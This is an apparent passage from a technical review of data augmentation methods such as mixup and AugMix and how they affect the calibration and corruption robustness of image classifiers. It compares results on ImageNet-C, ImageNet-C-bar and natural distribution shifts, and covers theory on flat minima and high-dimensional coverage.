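In a first test, Qin and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 with five distortions, including rotation and shearing, and gradually allowed stronger ones. With one-class labels, clean accuracy dropped as the distortions got stronger. AutoLabel avoided most of that drop and gave a lower ECE on both CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-100-C. The improvement was larger on CIFAR-100-C, whose corruptions include none of the five distortions. They also report better calibration when they applied AutoLabel to mixup.

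This correction is more specific than mixup or a single temperature because it uses different targets for light and heavy distortions. Unlike mixup, it needs held-out labelled images for calibration.

Hu and colleagues tried to correct mixup without measuring calibration during training. Their method aims for a low loss on the worst dataset within a small distance $\rho$ of the training data. Finding that worst case directly is too hard, so they approximate it with a penalty on the gradient, which measures how fast the loss $\ell$ changes as the pixels change:

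$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i + \rho\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla \ell_i\|^q\right)^{1/q}$$

The exponent $q$ determines how strongly the largest gradients count. For mixup with $\alpha = 1$, the penalty lowered the ECE from 14.03% to 7.54% on clean CIFAR-10 and from 12.44% to 7.25% on CIFAR-10-C, and accuracy rose slightly on both. With weak mixing, $\alpha = 0.2$, it lowered the ECE on clean images from 2.52% to 1.12% but raised it on corrupted images from 10.14% to 10.98%. These results would be consistent with the penalty restoring some confidence, which helps an underconfident network and hurts one that is still overconfident on corrupted images.

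Hu and colleagues did not compare the penalty with temperature scaling, which would probably do better on clean images. Fitting a temperature reduced the ECE of Wang and colleagues' 18-layer network, also trained with mixup at $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10, from 12.1% to 0.94%. The penalty's improvement on corrupted images is more interesting, because a temperature fitted on clean photographs would raise confidence on corrupted ones whether or not the network's accuracy justified it.

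### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Many systems use confidence to decide which cases to pass to a person. A hospital might have a doctor check the 10% of scans the classifier is least sure about. For this purpose, the order of the confidences matters more than their size, and temperature scaling changes the order little. With two classes, it never changes which of two images has the higher confidence. With more classes, it can change the order only when the two images differ in how their remaining probability is spread over the other classes. If training makes the order worse, a fitted temperature can bring the ECE close to zero without correcting the order.

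Label smoothing, which mixup performs on average, can do this kind of damage. Suppose the network's favoured class is right with probability $q$ on a certain kind of image. With one-class labels, the average target for that class is $q$. Smoothing by $\varepsilon$ over $K$ classes changes it to $(1-\varepsilon)q + \varepsilon/K$. The target has dropped by

$$\varepsilon\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

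and training pushes the winning score down by an extra amount in proportion. For ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the drop is 0.085 when the network is right 95% of the time and 0.040 when it is right half the time. Smoothing therefore holds back the scores of probably correct predictions more than those of doubtful ones, which brings the two groups closer together.

Xia and colleagues gave this explanation in 2024, after finding that label smoothing made confidence worse at picking out a network's mistakes in a range of large-scale tasks. Zhu and colleagues had earlier studied several popular calibration methods, including mixup, and found that they often separated right from wrong predictions less well than standard training did, even when they reduced the calibration error.

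Mixup differs from plain smoothing because its labels match its images, so the calculation doesn't carry over exactly. Networks trained with mixup also tend to make fewer mistakes. A network with a slightly worse ranking may still leave fewer errors among the cases it keeps, so a hospital choosing between two classifiers should compare the errors that remain after the doctor has taken the doubtful scans.

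## The case that augmentation protects only against distortions like those in training

A network can do well on a benchmark of corrupted images without being robust in general if its training distortions resemble those in the benchmark. On this view, training makes a network robust to the distortions it has seen and to similar ones, and the gain shrinks as the similarity does. AugMix's low error on ImageNet-C would then be weak evidence of robustness to glare, a dirty lens or any other distortion unlike those used in training.

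### Early evidence on blur and noise

Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix partly in response to two earlier studies. Vasiljevic and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, showed that training on several kinds of blur can fail to help with a new kind, or even with the same kind at a different setting. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, showed that training on one distortion often fails to help with others, because networks tend to memorise properties of the distortion they train on.

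But augmentation sometimes also helps with distortions not used in training. For example, AugMix reduced errors on noisy and blurred images, although none of its operations adds noise or blur. To predict when this happens, researchers need a definition of similarity between distortions that doesn't depend on their names.

### Noise, fog and spatial frequency

One candidate is spatial frequency, which Yin and colleagues (2019) used in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and form its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next and form its fine detail.

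Photographs have most of their contrast at low frequencies. Random pixel noise has equal strength at all frequencies, so it hides the fine detail but barely affects the broad shapes. A network trained on noisy images therefore learns to rely less on fine detail, which should help with any corruption that mainly alters high frequencies. Fog and reduced contrast mainly alter low frequencies, so training on noise shouldn't help with them. It may hurt, because the network depends more on the part of the image that fog changes.

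The ImageNet experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues included a network trained with uniform noise in random patches of the image. Its errors, as a percentage of AlexNet's, partly fit this account:

| Corruption | Standard training | Noise in patches | AugMix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 67 | 65 |
| Impulse noise | 82 | 70 | 67 |
| Fog | 75 | 75 | 67 |
| Contrast | 79 | 77 | 58 |

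Training on images with added noise helped with two other kinds of noise but did almost nothing for fog and contrast. It didn't hurt performance on fog and contrast either, perhaps because the noise covered only part of each image.

AugMix helped with all four. To see why, Hendrycks and colleagues added 1,024 wave patterns to the CIFAR-10 test images, one pattern at a time, and measured the error for each. The standard network was robust at low frequencies, but its error exceeded 80% at high ones. The AugMix network was equally robust at low frequencies and much more robust at middle and high ones. AugMix therefore avoids the trade-off that the frequency account predicts for noise, though the test doesn't show which of its operations is responsible.

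### Measuring the distance between distortions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, developed a more general measure. They began with a small experiment on CIFAR-10, training each network with one type of operation and overlaying several randomly distorted copies of each image, as in AugMix. None of the operations was a blur, but geometric operations such as shifting still made the networks much better at recognising motion-blurred images, while colour operations did not help. Overlaid shifted copies look blurred, so leaving out blur operations doesn't keep blurred images out of the training data.

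To measure such resemblance, they describe a distortion $t$ by its average effect on the last hidden layer of a network that has trained without any of the distortions under study. If $h(x)$ is that layer's output for image $x$, then

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[h(t(x)) - h(x)\bigr]$$

Two distortions are similar if these average effects are close, even when they change the individual pixels in different ways.

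An augmentation method produces many different distortions, so its distance from a corruption could mean several things. Mintun and colleagues use the distance from the corruption's average effect to the nearest distortion in a large random sample $A$ from the method:

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \bigl\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \bigr\|$$

They call this the minimal sample distance. The average $\mathbb{E}_c$ runs over random versions of the corruption.

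They chose the nearest distortion because networks can learn from rare examples. When they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images was almost zero. The distance between averages doesn't reflect the effect of these rare examples. Suppose the average effect of impulse noise is at the point (0, 10), and a training method produces distortions at (10, 0) 95% of the time and at (0, 9) the other 5%. The method's average is 13.5 units from impulse noise, but its nearest distortion is only 1 unit away.

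### How well the distance predicts error

Mintun and colleagues took nine operations from AugMix, five geometric and four that alter colour, and used every possible subset as an augmentation scheme, 512 in all. They trained a network with each scheme and compared its error on each CIFAR-10-C corruption with the distance between the scheme and that corruption. The rank correlation was above 0.6 on 12 of the 15 corruptions, where 1 would mean that distance and error rank the schemes in the same order. Brightness was one of the exceptions, possibly because it varies so much between ordinary photographs that the features represent it poorly.

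Part of this correlation could come from variety alone. A scheme with more operations produces more kinds of image, so its nearest distortion tends to be closer to any given corruption, and variety might also reduce errors for other reasons. The effects of individual operations suggest that resemblance matters too. Adding solarizing, which creates bright pixels, brought schemes much closer to impulse noise but hardly changed their distance to motion blur. Adding horizontal shifts brought them closer to motion blur but not to impulse noise.

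Published methods mostly followed the same pattern. Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to part of an image, was close to the noise corruptions and to glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels. AutoAugment was close to contrast and defocus blur. But on fog, AutoAugment's distance did not predict its error.

### Ten dissimilar corruptions

If resemblance explains much of the gain on ImageNet-C, the gain should shrink on corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and patterns that hide parts of the image. They kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space and set the severities so that a network with standard training made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. They fixed this procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results. The new benchmark is ImageNet-C-bar,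 and it also has a CIFAR-10 version.

The table gives plain error rates for ResNet-50, not percentages of AlexNet's errors. The last two columns subtract each error from that of standard training:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on C | Gain on C-bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
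| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarially learned noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

DeepAugment distorts images by altering the signals inside an image-to-image network. Its results, and those for learned noise, come from networks that other researchers trained with different settings.

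Every method gained less on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-C-bar AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth. On CIFAR-10, AugMix kept about 70% of its gain, with an error of 11.1% on the old corruptions and 16.0% on the new ones, compared with about 27% on both for standard training.

The new corruptions are not simply harder, since five networks whose robustness didn't come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent decline on them. Three of the five made fewer errors on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the largest increase in error was 1.1 points.

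AugMix's gains vary widely between corruptions. Nearly half of its 5.3-point average gain on ImageNet-C-bar comes from blue noise, where its error fell from 68.6% to 43.2%. Blue noise resembles impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may have wrongly placed it far away. Most of the rest comes from single-frequency waves and concentric sine waves, which is consistent with AugMix's robustness in the frequency test. On sparkles, inverse sparkles and plasma noise, AugMix was at most 0.3 points better than standard training. So even the gain that carries over may depend on a narrower kind of resemblance.

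Patch Gaussian's results on CIFAR-10 also fit the frequency account. Its error on blue noise, which is strongest at high frequencies, fell from 42.9% to 9.0%. Its error on brownish noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, rose from 27.2% to 30.1%, as the account predicts.

The distance measure does not account well for training on stylised images, which are photographs redrawn in the style of paintings. These images look unlike every corruption in either benchmark, but most of their benefit disappeared on ImageNet-C-bar. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training mainly helps with high-frequency corruptions, which are less common in that benchmark. Their distance is therefore a useful predictor for simple operations, but it does not fully explain robustness.

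They recommend using separate sets of distortions for training, validation and testing, as researchers do with images. ImageNet-C has only 15 types of corruption, and many augmentation methods use about ten basic operations, so researchers can easily tune a method to the benchmark by accident. The extra validation corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C don't solve this, because they resemble the test corruptions.

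### Mixup on dissimilar corruptions

Mintun and colleagues left mixup out because it changes labels as well as images. Later studies tested it on both sets of corruptions. Siedel and colleagues trained a 28-layer wide residual network with several methods, and their table gives accuracy:

| Training | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar | TinyImageNet-C | TinyImageNet-C-bar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
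| Standard | 48.1% | 46.7% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| AugMix | 63.0% | 58.3% | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 53.0% | 58.1% | 30.3% | 38.2% |
| Random Erasing | 48.8% | 52.3% | 26.4% | 32.1% |
| Random Erasing and noise | 62.4% | 55.9% | 27.5% | 33.3% |

AugMix was 10 points ahead of mixup and CutMix on CIFAR-100-C but level with them on the dissimilar corruptions. On TinyImageNet, it led by 6 points on the standard corruptions and trailed by 4 on the dissimilar ones. Results on the standard corruptions alone would therefore favor AugMix on both datasets.

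Resemblance may also help explain why mixup and CutMix did so well. The CIFAR version of C-bar includes a checkerboard that hides parts of each image. CutMix and Random Erasing, which blanks out part of an image, hide parts of images in a similar way during training. Random Erasing gained less than 1 point on CIFAR-100-C but nearly 6 on C-bar. Adding noise to it gained a further 13.6 points on CIFAR-100-C but only 3.6 on C-bar, even though Siedel and colleagues excluded every noise type that appears in the tests. C-bar therefore favours some augmentations, and the original benchmark favours others.

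A comparison on full-size ImageNet also favours mixup. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, report that a ResNet-50 with standard training had corruption errors of 76.7 on ImageNet-C and 79.4 on ImageNet-C-bar. AugMix lowered these to 72.8 and 74.8, and mixup to 71.7 and 71.4. Neither method's gain was smaller on ImageNet-C-bar, the dissimilar set. But the training recipe may have put AugMix at a disadvantage, since it reached 68.4 on ImageNet-C after 180 epochs in its original tests.

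### Does excluding the test corruptions answer the objection?

AugMix leaves out every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, yet it reduced errors on all 15 corruptions, and on CIFAR-10-C it did so at every severity level. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that AugMix trains directly on the test corruptions.

Blending may still make training images resemble the test distortions, because it creates effects that none of the operations has alone. AugMix's largest gain on ImageNet-C was on contrast, possibly because of solarizing. If a bright pixel of value 240 is next to a darker one of 100, solarizing inverts the bright pixel to 15 and may leave the darker one unchanged. An equal blend of the original and the solarized copy then has values of 127.5 and 100, so the difference between the pixels falls from 140 to 27.5. The second-largest gain was on motion blur, and overlaying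 shifted copies of an image produces a similar effect. No experiment has tested how much of either gain comes from these effects.

The breadth of the improvement does count in AugMix's favour, though. A method that produces many kinds of distortion is more likely to produce something similar to a corruption nobody planned for. Mintun and colleagues also found that adding many operations unlike a corruption lowers accuracy much less than adding a few similar ones raises it. A designer who doesn't know what a network will encounter can therefore reasonably include a wide range of distortions.

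### The flat-minima account

A broader reply is that augmentation makes networks robust to any kind of distortion. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) bases this claim on flat minima, where small changes to a network's weights barely raise the loss. Earlier work had linked flat minima to better performance on new data.

Their argument begins with the observation that a small change $\delta$ to the image can have the same effect on the output as a small change $\Delta$ to the weights. To a first approximation, this happens when

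$$J_x \delta = J_\theta \Delta$$

where $J_x$ and $J_\theta$ describe how fast the outputs change with the pixels and the weights. Suppose augmentation covers every image within some radius of each training image, and the network fits them all perfectly. Its loss then stays at zero for all sufficiently small changes to the weights too, so the minimum is flat. Yoo and Yoon use this to bound the error on any new distribution:

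$$\text{error on new data} < \text{training loss} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{Div} + \text{complexity term}$$

Div measures how much the new distribution differs from the original one, and wider coverage around the training images makes the complexity term smaller.

The bound is of little use for corrupted images. Half of Div is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of images. If a simple program can almost always tell foggy photographs from clear ones, that difference is close to 1, which an error rate can't exceed anyway. Augmentation doesn't reduce this term, so the theorem doesn't show that robustness carries over to dissimilar distortions.

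The condition on coverage is also demanding. The augmented images must fill the space around the original in every direction, but AugMix combines a limited set of operations and can reach only some directions. Yoo and Yoon checked how close the augmented images come to the original, not how many directions they cover. Their results for CIFAR-100 were:

| Training | Images within 0.1 of the original | Sharpness | Clean error | CIFAR-100-C error | Rise |
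| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | – | 2.37 | 35.2% | 59.1% | 23.9 |
| AugMix | 2.0% | 1.87 | 29.6% | 42.6% | 13.0 |
| RandAugment | 0.6% | 1.67 | 25.8% | 46.6% | 20.8 |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 1.40 | 25.3% | 35.1% | 9.8 |
| DeepAugment | 0% | 2.38 | 50.8% | 62.3% | 11.6 |
| StyleAug | 0% | 3.39 | 61.2% | 70.9% | 9.7 |

Lower sharpness means a flatter minimum. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations, and StyleAug changes an image's style.

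The three methods that produce images close to the original have flatter minima and lower corruption errors, as the theory predicts. But ranking the six networks by sharpness gives exactly the same order as ranking them by error on clean images. StyleAug has the sharpest minimum, yet its error rises the least from clean to corrupted images (last column). Flatness may therefore reflect how well a network classifies clean images more than how well it withstands corruption.

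On ImageNet, AugMix again produced many images close to the originals, but its loss minimum was hardly flatter than that of standard training, and its corruption error was nearly the same (69.34% versus 69.37%). These results come from a single run of a small network trained for 50 epochs.

Yoo and Yoon also tested on the dissimilar CIFAR corruptions, which should be the decisive comparison. However, they report an AugMix error of 1.7% on the CIFAR-10 version, lower than the same network's 4.4% error on clean images. Mintun and colleagues had measured 16.0% for AugMix on these corruptions, so the new figures are hard to trust. The theory also excludes methods that change labels, so it doesn't apply to mixup.

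### Synthetic images, style transfer and selected filters

Recent methods score higher by combining more sources of variety. Siedel and colleagues train on real photographs mixed with images from a diffusion model. They redraw some of both in the style of 1,000 paintings and apply TrivialAugment, which selects simple distortions at random. Synthetic images often have unrealistic textures, and the researchers believe replacing those textures makes the network learn from shapes instead.

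Simple distortions and style transfer provided most of the gain on CIFAR-100-C. TrivialAugment alone raised accuracy from 48.8% to 65.9%. Adding style transfer raised it to 70.1%, and adding synthetic images raised it to 71.6%. Synthetic images helped more on TinyImageNet-C, raising accuracy from 44.4% to 48.0%. Adding mixup and CutMix to the full method lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points on both datasets.

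The method's lead shrinks on dissimilar corruptions. On CIFAR-100-C, its best version at normal training length reached 73.0%, almost 5 points more than TrivialAugment combined with Noisy Feature Mixup, the form of mixup that NoisyMix uses. On the dissimilar set, both reached about 62.5%. On TinyImageNet, the lead fell from 9 points to 4. More varied augmentation still improved robustness to dissimilar corruptions over standard training, but results on the standard benchmark overstated its advantage over simpler methods.

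Yang and colleagues change the network's filters during training. Early on, they compare how the first-stage filters respond to clean and corrupted copies of the same images. They keep the half whose outputs change least and replace the other half with rearranged copies of the kept filters, such as flipped versions. Ordinary training then continues, and the finished network needs no extra computation.

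With AugMix, this lowered the corruption error on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1 but raised it on ImageNet-C-bar from 74.8 to 75.4. With TrivialAugment and label smoothing, there were gains of about 3 points on the first benchmark and slight losses on the second. With Mixup, the gain was 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but only 0.3 on ImageNet-C-bar. The larger ConvNeXt network, trained with a modern recipe, improved by about 3 points on both, so the benefit isn't always confined to the standard corruptions. The method also reduced clean accuracy in most of these cases, by 1.3 points with AugMix.

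### Which augmentations lead now

Siedel and colleagues claim the best published accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, with 93.5% and 74.9% after 600 epochs. NoisyMix, the previous leader, reached 92.8% and 72.8% when they trained it for as long. Their figures are from the best of three runs, so the lead of less than a point on CIFAR-10-C may not be meaningful. On the dissimilar corruptions, their best networks reached 88.4% and 64.3%.

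No augmentation leads as clearly on ImageNet-C, because studies use different networks and training recipes. DeepAugment combined with AugMix did best in Mintun and colleagues' comparison, and DeepAugment alone did best in Yoo and Yoon's. Yang and colleagues tested neither, and found TrivialAugment slightly ahead of mixup and AugMix. In their experiments, a modern training recipe lowered ResNet-50's corruption error from 76.7 to 66.5, and ConvNeXt reached 53.6 even before they changed its filters. Both improvements are larger than the difference between any two augmentations they compared.

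## How much of deployment can training distortions cover?

If augmentation helps mostly with distortions like those in training, fully covering deployment would mean training on every condition the network will meet. That is harder than a benchmark with 15 types of corruption suggests, because conditions combine. One photograph can have fog, motion blur and heavy compression at the same time.

### Counting the conditions

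Each of the 75 corrupted versions of ImageNet-C applies one of 15 corruption types at one of five severities. When two corruptions are combined, their order matters, because blurring a noisy photograph smooths away much of the noise, while adding noise to a blurred photograph leaves the grain sharp. Ordered pairs of different types give 15 × 14 × 5² = 5,250 conditions, and ordered triples give 15 × 14 × 13 × 5³ = 341,250.

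Applying every triple to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would produce about 17 billion images. Random sampling covers only a small fraction of the triples. AugMix makes two distorted copies of each image per epoch, so 200 epochs give 400 copies of each image, or one for every 850 triples.

The count exaggerates the problem in one way, because fog at severity 3 looks much like fog at severities 2 and 4, and a network hardly needs separate examples of each. But it also leaves out many changes, such as a new camera, an unusual viewing angle or a different country, because it covers only the 15 types the benchmark's designers chose.

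### What high dimension does to distance and interpolation

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Mixup examples lie on the line segments between pairs of training images. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion such segments, but a segment has no volume, so together they fill none of the space.

AugMix reaches a somewhat richer set of points around each photograph. It mixes three chains of at most three operations, so for any given choice of operations, the result depends on at most 12 adjustable numbers: up to nine strengths, two chain weights (the third follows, because they add up to 1) and the weight of the original image. The distorted copies therefore form a family of at most 12 dimensions inside a space of 3,072.

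Random points in such a space are also all roughly the same distance apart. If every colour value were a random number between 0 and 1, two images would be 22.6 units apart on average, typically varying by only about 1% from pair to pair. Even the nearest of 50,000 random training images would be only about 5% closer to a new image than the average one. In two dimensions, by contrast, distances between random points typically vary by about half their average. Distances between real photographs vary more than those between random images because neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

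Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, examined what this means for interpolation. By their definition, a network interpolates when a new input lies in the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The hull contains every mixup segment, as well as blends of any number of images. They cite a theorem about $N$ points drawn at random from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls inside the hull if

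$$N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and almost surely outside it if $N$ is smaller. Taken as a rough rule, this means that 50,000 examples are enough for about 42 dimensions. For 3,072 dimensions, the number would have about 459 digits.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images, which do not fill a ball evenly. They passed CIFAR images through an 18-layer residual network trained on ImageNet and picked some of its 512 internal features at random. With 10 features, 92% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 21% with 20 features and to zero with 30. In their simulations, the number of examples needed depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contained the data, so confining the data to a single curve didn't help if the curve wound through many dimensions.

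They don't conclude that networks must fail outside the hull. A standard network classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, even though practically all of them lie outside it. This undermines both the idea that mixup works by filling in the region where test images will fall and the idea that a network will fail on an input merely because training did not cover that point.

### Five photographs of a rare class

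Skewed labels make coverage harder, because a network needs examples of each class under each condition. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so the 75 single corruptions make 7,500 combinations of class and condition. In the skewed version, the smallest class has five images to cover all 75 conditions.

If one photograph in ten shows fog, the chance that five photographs include no fog is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 500 photographs, it is practically zero. For a condition that appears in one photograph in a hundred, the chance of missing it is 95% with five photographs and less than 1% with 500.

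AugMix can imitate some of the missing conditions. But if the five photographs all show foxes standing side-on in snow, 200 epochs of AugMix produce 2,000 distorted pictures of the same five foxes. Some are tilted and some have odd colours, but none shows a different fox, a fox from the front or a fox on grass. The consistency loss doesn't discourage the network from relying on the snow, because the snow is in every copy. Mixup overlays photographs of other classes and adjusts the label to match, but it adds no new foxes either.

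The common classes might make up for this. A network that has seen thousands of dogs against different backgrounds could learn to ignore the background for foxes too. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether such learning carries over. They used images of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, with 4,828 training examples in the largest class and five in the smallest. In one version of the dataset they rotated every image by a random angle, in another they varied the background brightness, and in a third they varied the stroke thickness. After training, they applied further changes of the same kind to test images and used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the predictions shifted.

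Predictions for rare classes shifted much more under all three kinds of change. Showing the network the rare images more often reduced the difference but did not remove it, because repeating five images adds no new angles. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in datasets they built so that every class had the same number of original characters and the larger classes differed only in having more transformed versions of them. Networks therefore learned much of their invariance separately for each class, even though rotation affects every character in the same way.

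Augmentation helps if the designer knows what variation the training data lacks. When Zhou and colleagues applied the true change in stroke thickness to all classes during training, average accuracy across classes rose from 50.4% to 60.4%. This is a best case, since designers rarely know exactly how conditions vary. Zhou and colleagues propose instead training a generative model to learn the variation from the whole dataset and apply it to rare classes. On German traffic signs, photographed in varied light and against varied backgrounds, this raised the best average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.4%. It brought no improvement on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in 8,142 classes, possibly because the generator could not vary so many species without blurring the differences between them.

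### Learning what to ignore

A network need not see every condition if it learns which changes to ignore. Write $f(x)$ for its prediction on image $x$ and $t(x)$ for a distorted copy. The network is invariant to the distortion if $f(t(x)) = f(x)$. If this holds for two distortions on every image, including images that are already distorted, then

$$f(t_1(t_2(x))) = f(t_2(x)) = f(x)$$

Fifteen invariances would then cover all 341,250 triples, as long as the object remained recognisable. This assumes that each invariance also holds on images that are already distorted, but a network that ignores noise in clear photographs may not ignore it in foggy ones.

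Real perturbations also occupy only a small part of the 3,072-dimensional space. For example, a change in brightness and contrast multiplies every pixel value by one number and adds another, so a designer can sample these changes thoroughly by varying two numbers.

Training on noisy images helps even though it doesn't cover the noise in test images. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a CIFAR image about 5.5 units in a random direction. Two noisy copies of one photograph are about 7.8 units apart, so each is further from the other than from the original. The noise in a test image is therefore not close to the noise the network saw in training. Since training on noisy images still reduces errors on noisy test images, the network must have learned something general about noise.

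High dimension alone doesn't make augmentation fail. The harder problem is choosing distortions that teach a model the invariances it needs in deployment. Simple formulas describe noise and contrast well, but not the difference between a shopfront in Mexico and one in France.

### Evidence from natural shifts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions. Some conditions were artificial corruptions, while others used new, unmodified photographs. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they defined effective robustness as

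$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ are the accuracies on the original and new test sets, and $\beta$ gives the typical new-set accuracy of standard networks with the same original accuracy. Suppose standard networks with 76% on the original set get 64% on the new one, and those with 78% get 66%. If an augmentation method raises a network's accuracy from 76% to 78% on the original set and from 64% to 66% on the new one, the network is more accurate, but its effective robustness is still zero.

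One of the natural test sets was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had collected to reproduce the original test set. Across networks with robustness training or extra data, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so a linear fit would explain about 6% of the variation. Robustness methods also gave little or no benefit on ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

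Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the general conclusion that such methods don't help with natural shifts. They introduced ImageNet-R and compared errors on its paintings and other renditions with errors on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes:

| Network and training | Photographs, error | Renditions, error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, standard | 7.9% | 63.9% |
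| ResNet-50, speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152, standard | 6.8% | 58.7% |

AugMix lowered the error on renditions by 5 points, about as much as tripling the number of layers in the network. This is a real gain on images without synthetic distortions, although even the best network in the table still misclassified more than half of them. Taori and colleagues also found a gain on this test set, where DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points by their own measure.

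The results were different for photographs of shopfronts from Google Street View. The training set had 200,000 images from the United States, Canada and Mexico, taken in 2019 with one camera system and labelled with 20 types of business. Each test set changed only one of the year, the camera and the country. On each of them, the augmentation methods performed almost as well as one another. In France, the error roughly doubled whichever method the network had trained with. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues point to the different architecture and shop design there, which existing augmentations may not be varied enough to imitate.

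They also collected 1,000 photographs that were blurred when taken, and found that augmentation improved accuracy on them. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Augmentation can help with natural changes in texture and image quality, which its operations partly imitate, but there is much less evidence that it helps when the contents of the scene change.

### Do large pretrained models change this?

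Pretraining on more photographs can add new objects, poses and backgrounds, which AugMix can't. In the tests by Taori and colleagues, larger and more varied training sets were the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts. The gain on ImageNetV2 was small. The best network, trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6, while another network trained on the same collection showed no benefit.

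The effect on ImageNet-R was much larger, with an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points. Part of the reason may be that, as Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues note, a collection of a billion Instagram images includes renditions, whereas the people who built ImageNet asked only for photographs. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, with about ten times as many labelled images, lowered the error on renditions by only 1.1 points.

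CLIP, which is trained on images and captions, may benefit in the same way. *AspectCLIP* (2026), which proposes a change to CLIP's training, describes the model as impressively robust to sketches, cartoons and other renditions. CLIP's training images come from the web and probably include many drawings. Large pretrained models therefore do handle these shifts better, but a rare class will gain less if it is also rare in the pretraining data.

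Large pretrained models haven't made augmentation redundant. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that they did well on controlled datasets but were often less effective on real-world ones. Some augmentation methods, applied to networks that were also pretrained, beat the large models when the training data contained no spurious correlations. A spurious correlation links a class to a feature, such as the snow behind the foxes, in training but not in deployment. These correlations were harder to overcome than the study's other shifts, even several of those combined.

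Training a model to resist small pixel changes can also make it perform worse on natural variation. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares CLIP with versions fine-tuned to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes chosen to cause errors. The fine-tuned versions did worse than ordinary CLIP on natural variation in most cases, across classification, segmentation and answering questions about images.

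A model can also be accurate after a shift without being any less sensitive to it. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares models for tables of data, such as credit records. Models pretrained on real tables had the highest average AUROC after a shift, about 0.79, but also the largest average drop, about 0.019. They did better on the shifted data because they started higher.

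### Contrast changes in medical images

Hospitals differ in their scanners, protocols and patients, and no training set includes them all. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) tried AugMix on chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound. They tested each network on the original images and on copies with higher contrast. For ultrasound, they also tested copies with lower contrast, which can occur when an operator presses the probe too hard.

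AugMix gave better Brier scores than standard training on high-contrast X-rays. It also improved scores on high-contrast mammograms, but worsened them on unaltered ones. A clinic that rarely sees such a contrast change could therefore get worse scores overall with AugMix.

These tests provide little evidence about unforeseen conditions, because the networks trained with AugMix had already seen the same kinds of contrast change, which the original AugMix leaves out. Preparing for low contrast as well meant adding another distorted copy of every ultrasound image to the consistency loss. If each of the 75 single corruptions needed its own copy, the network would process 76 images for every training example.

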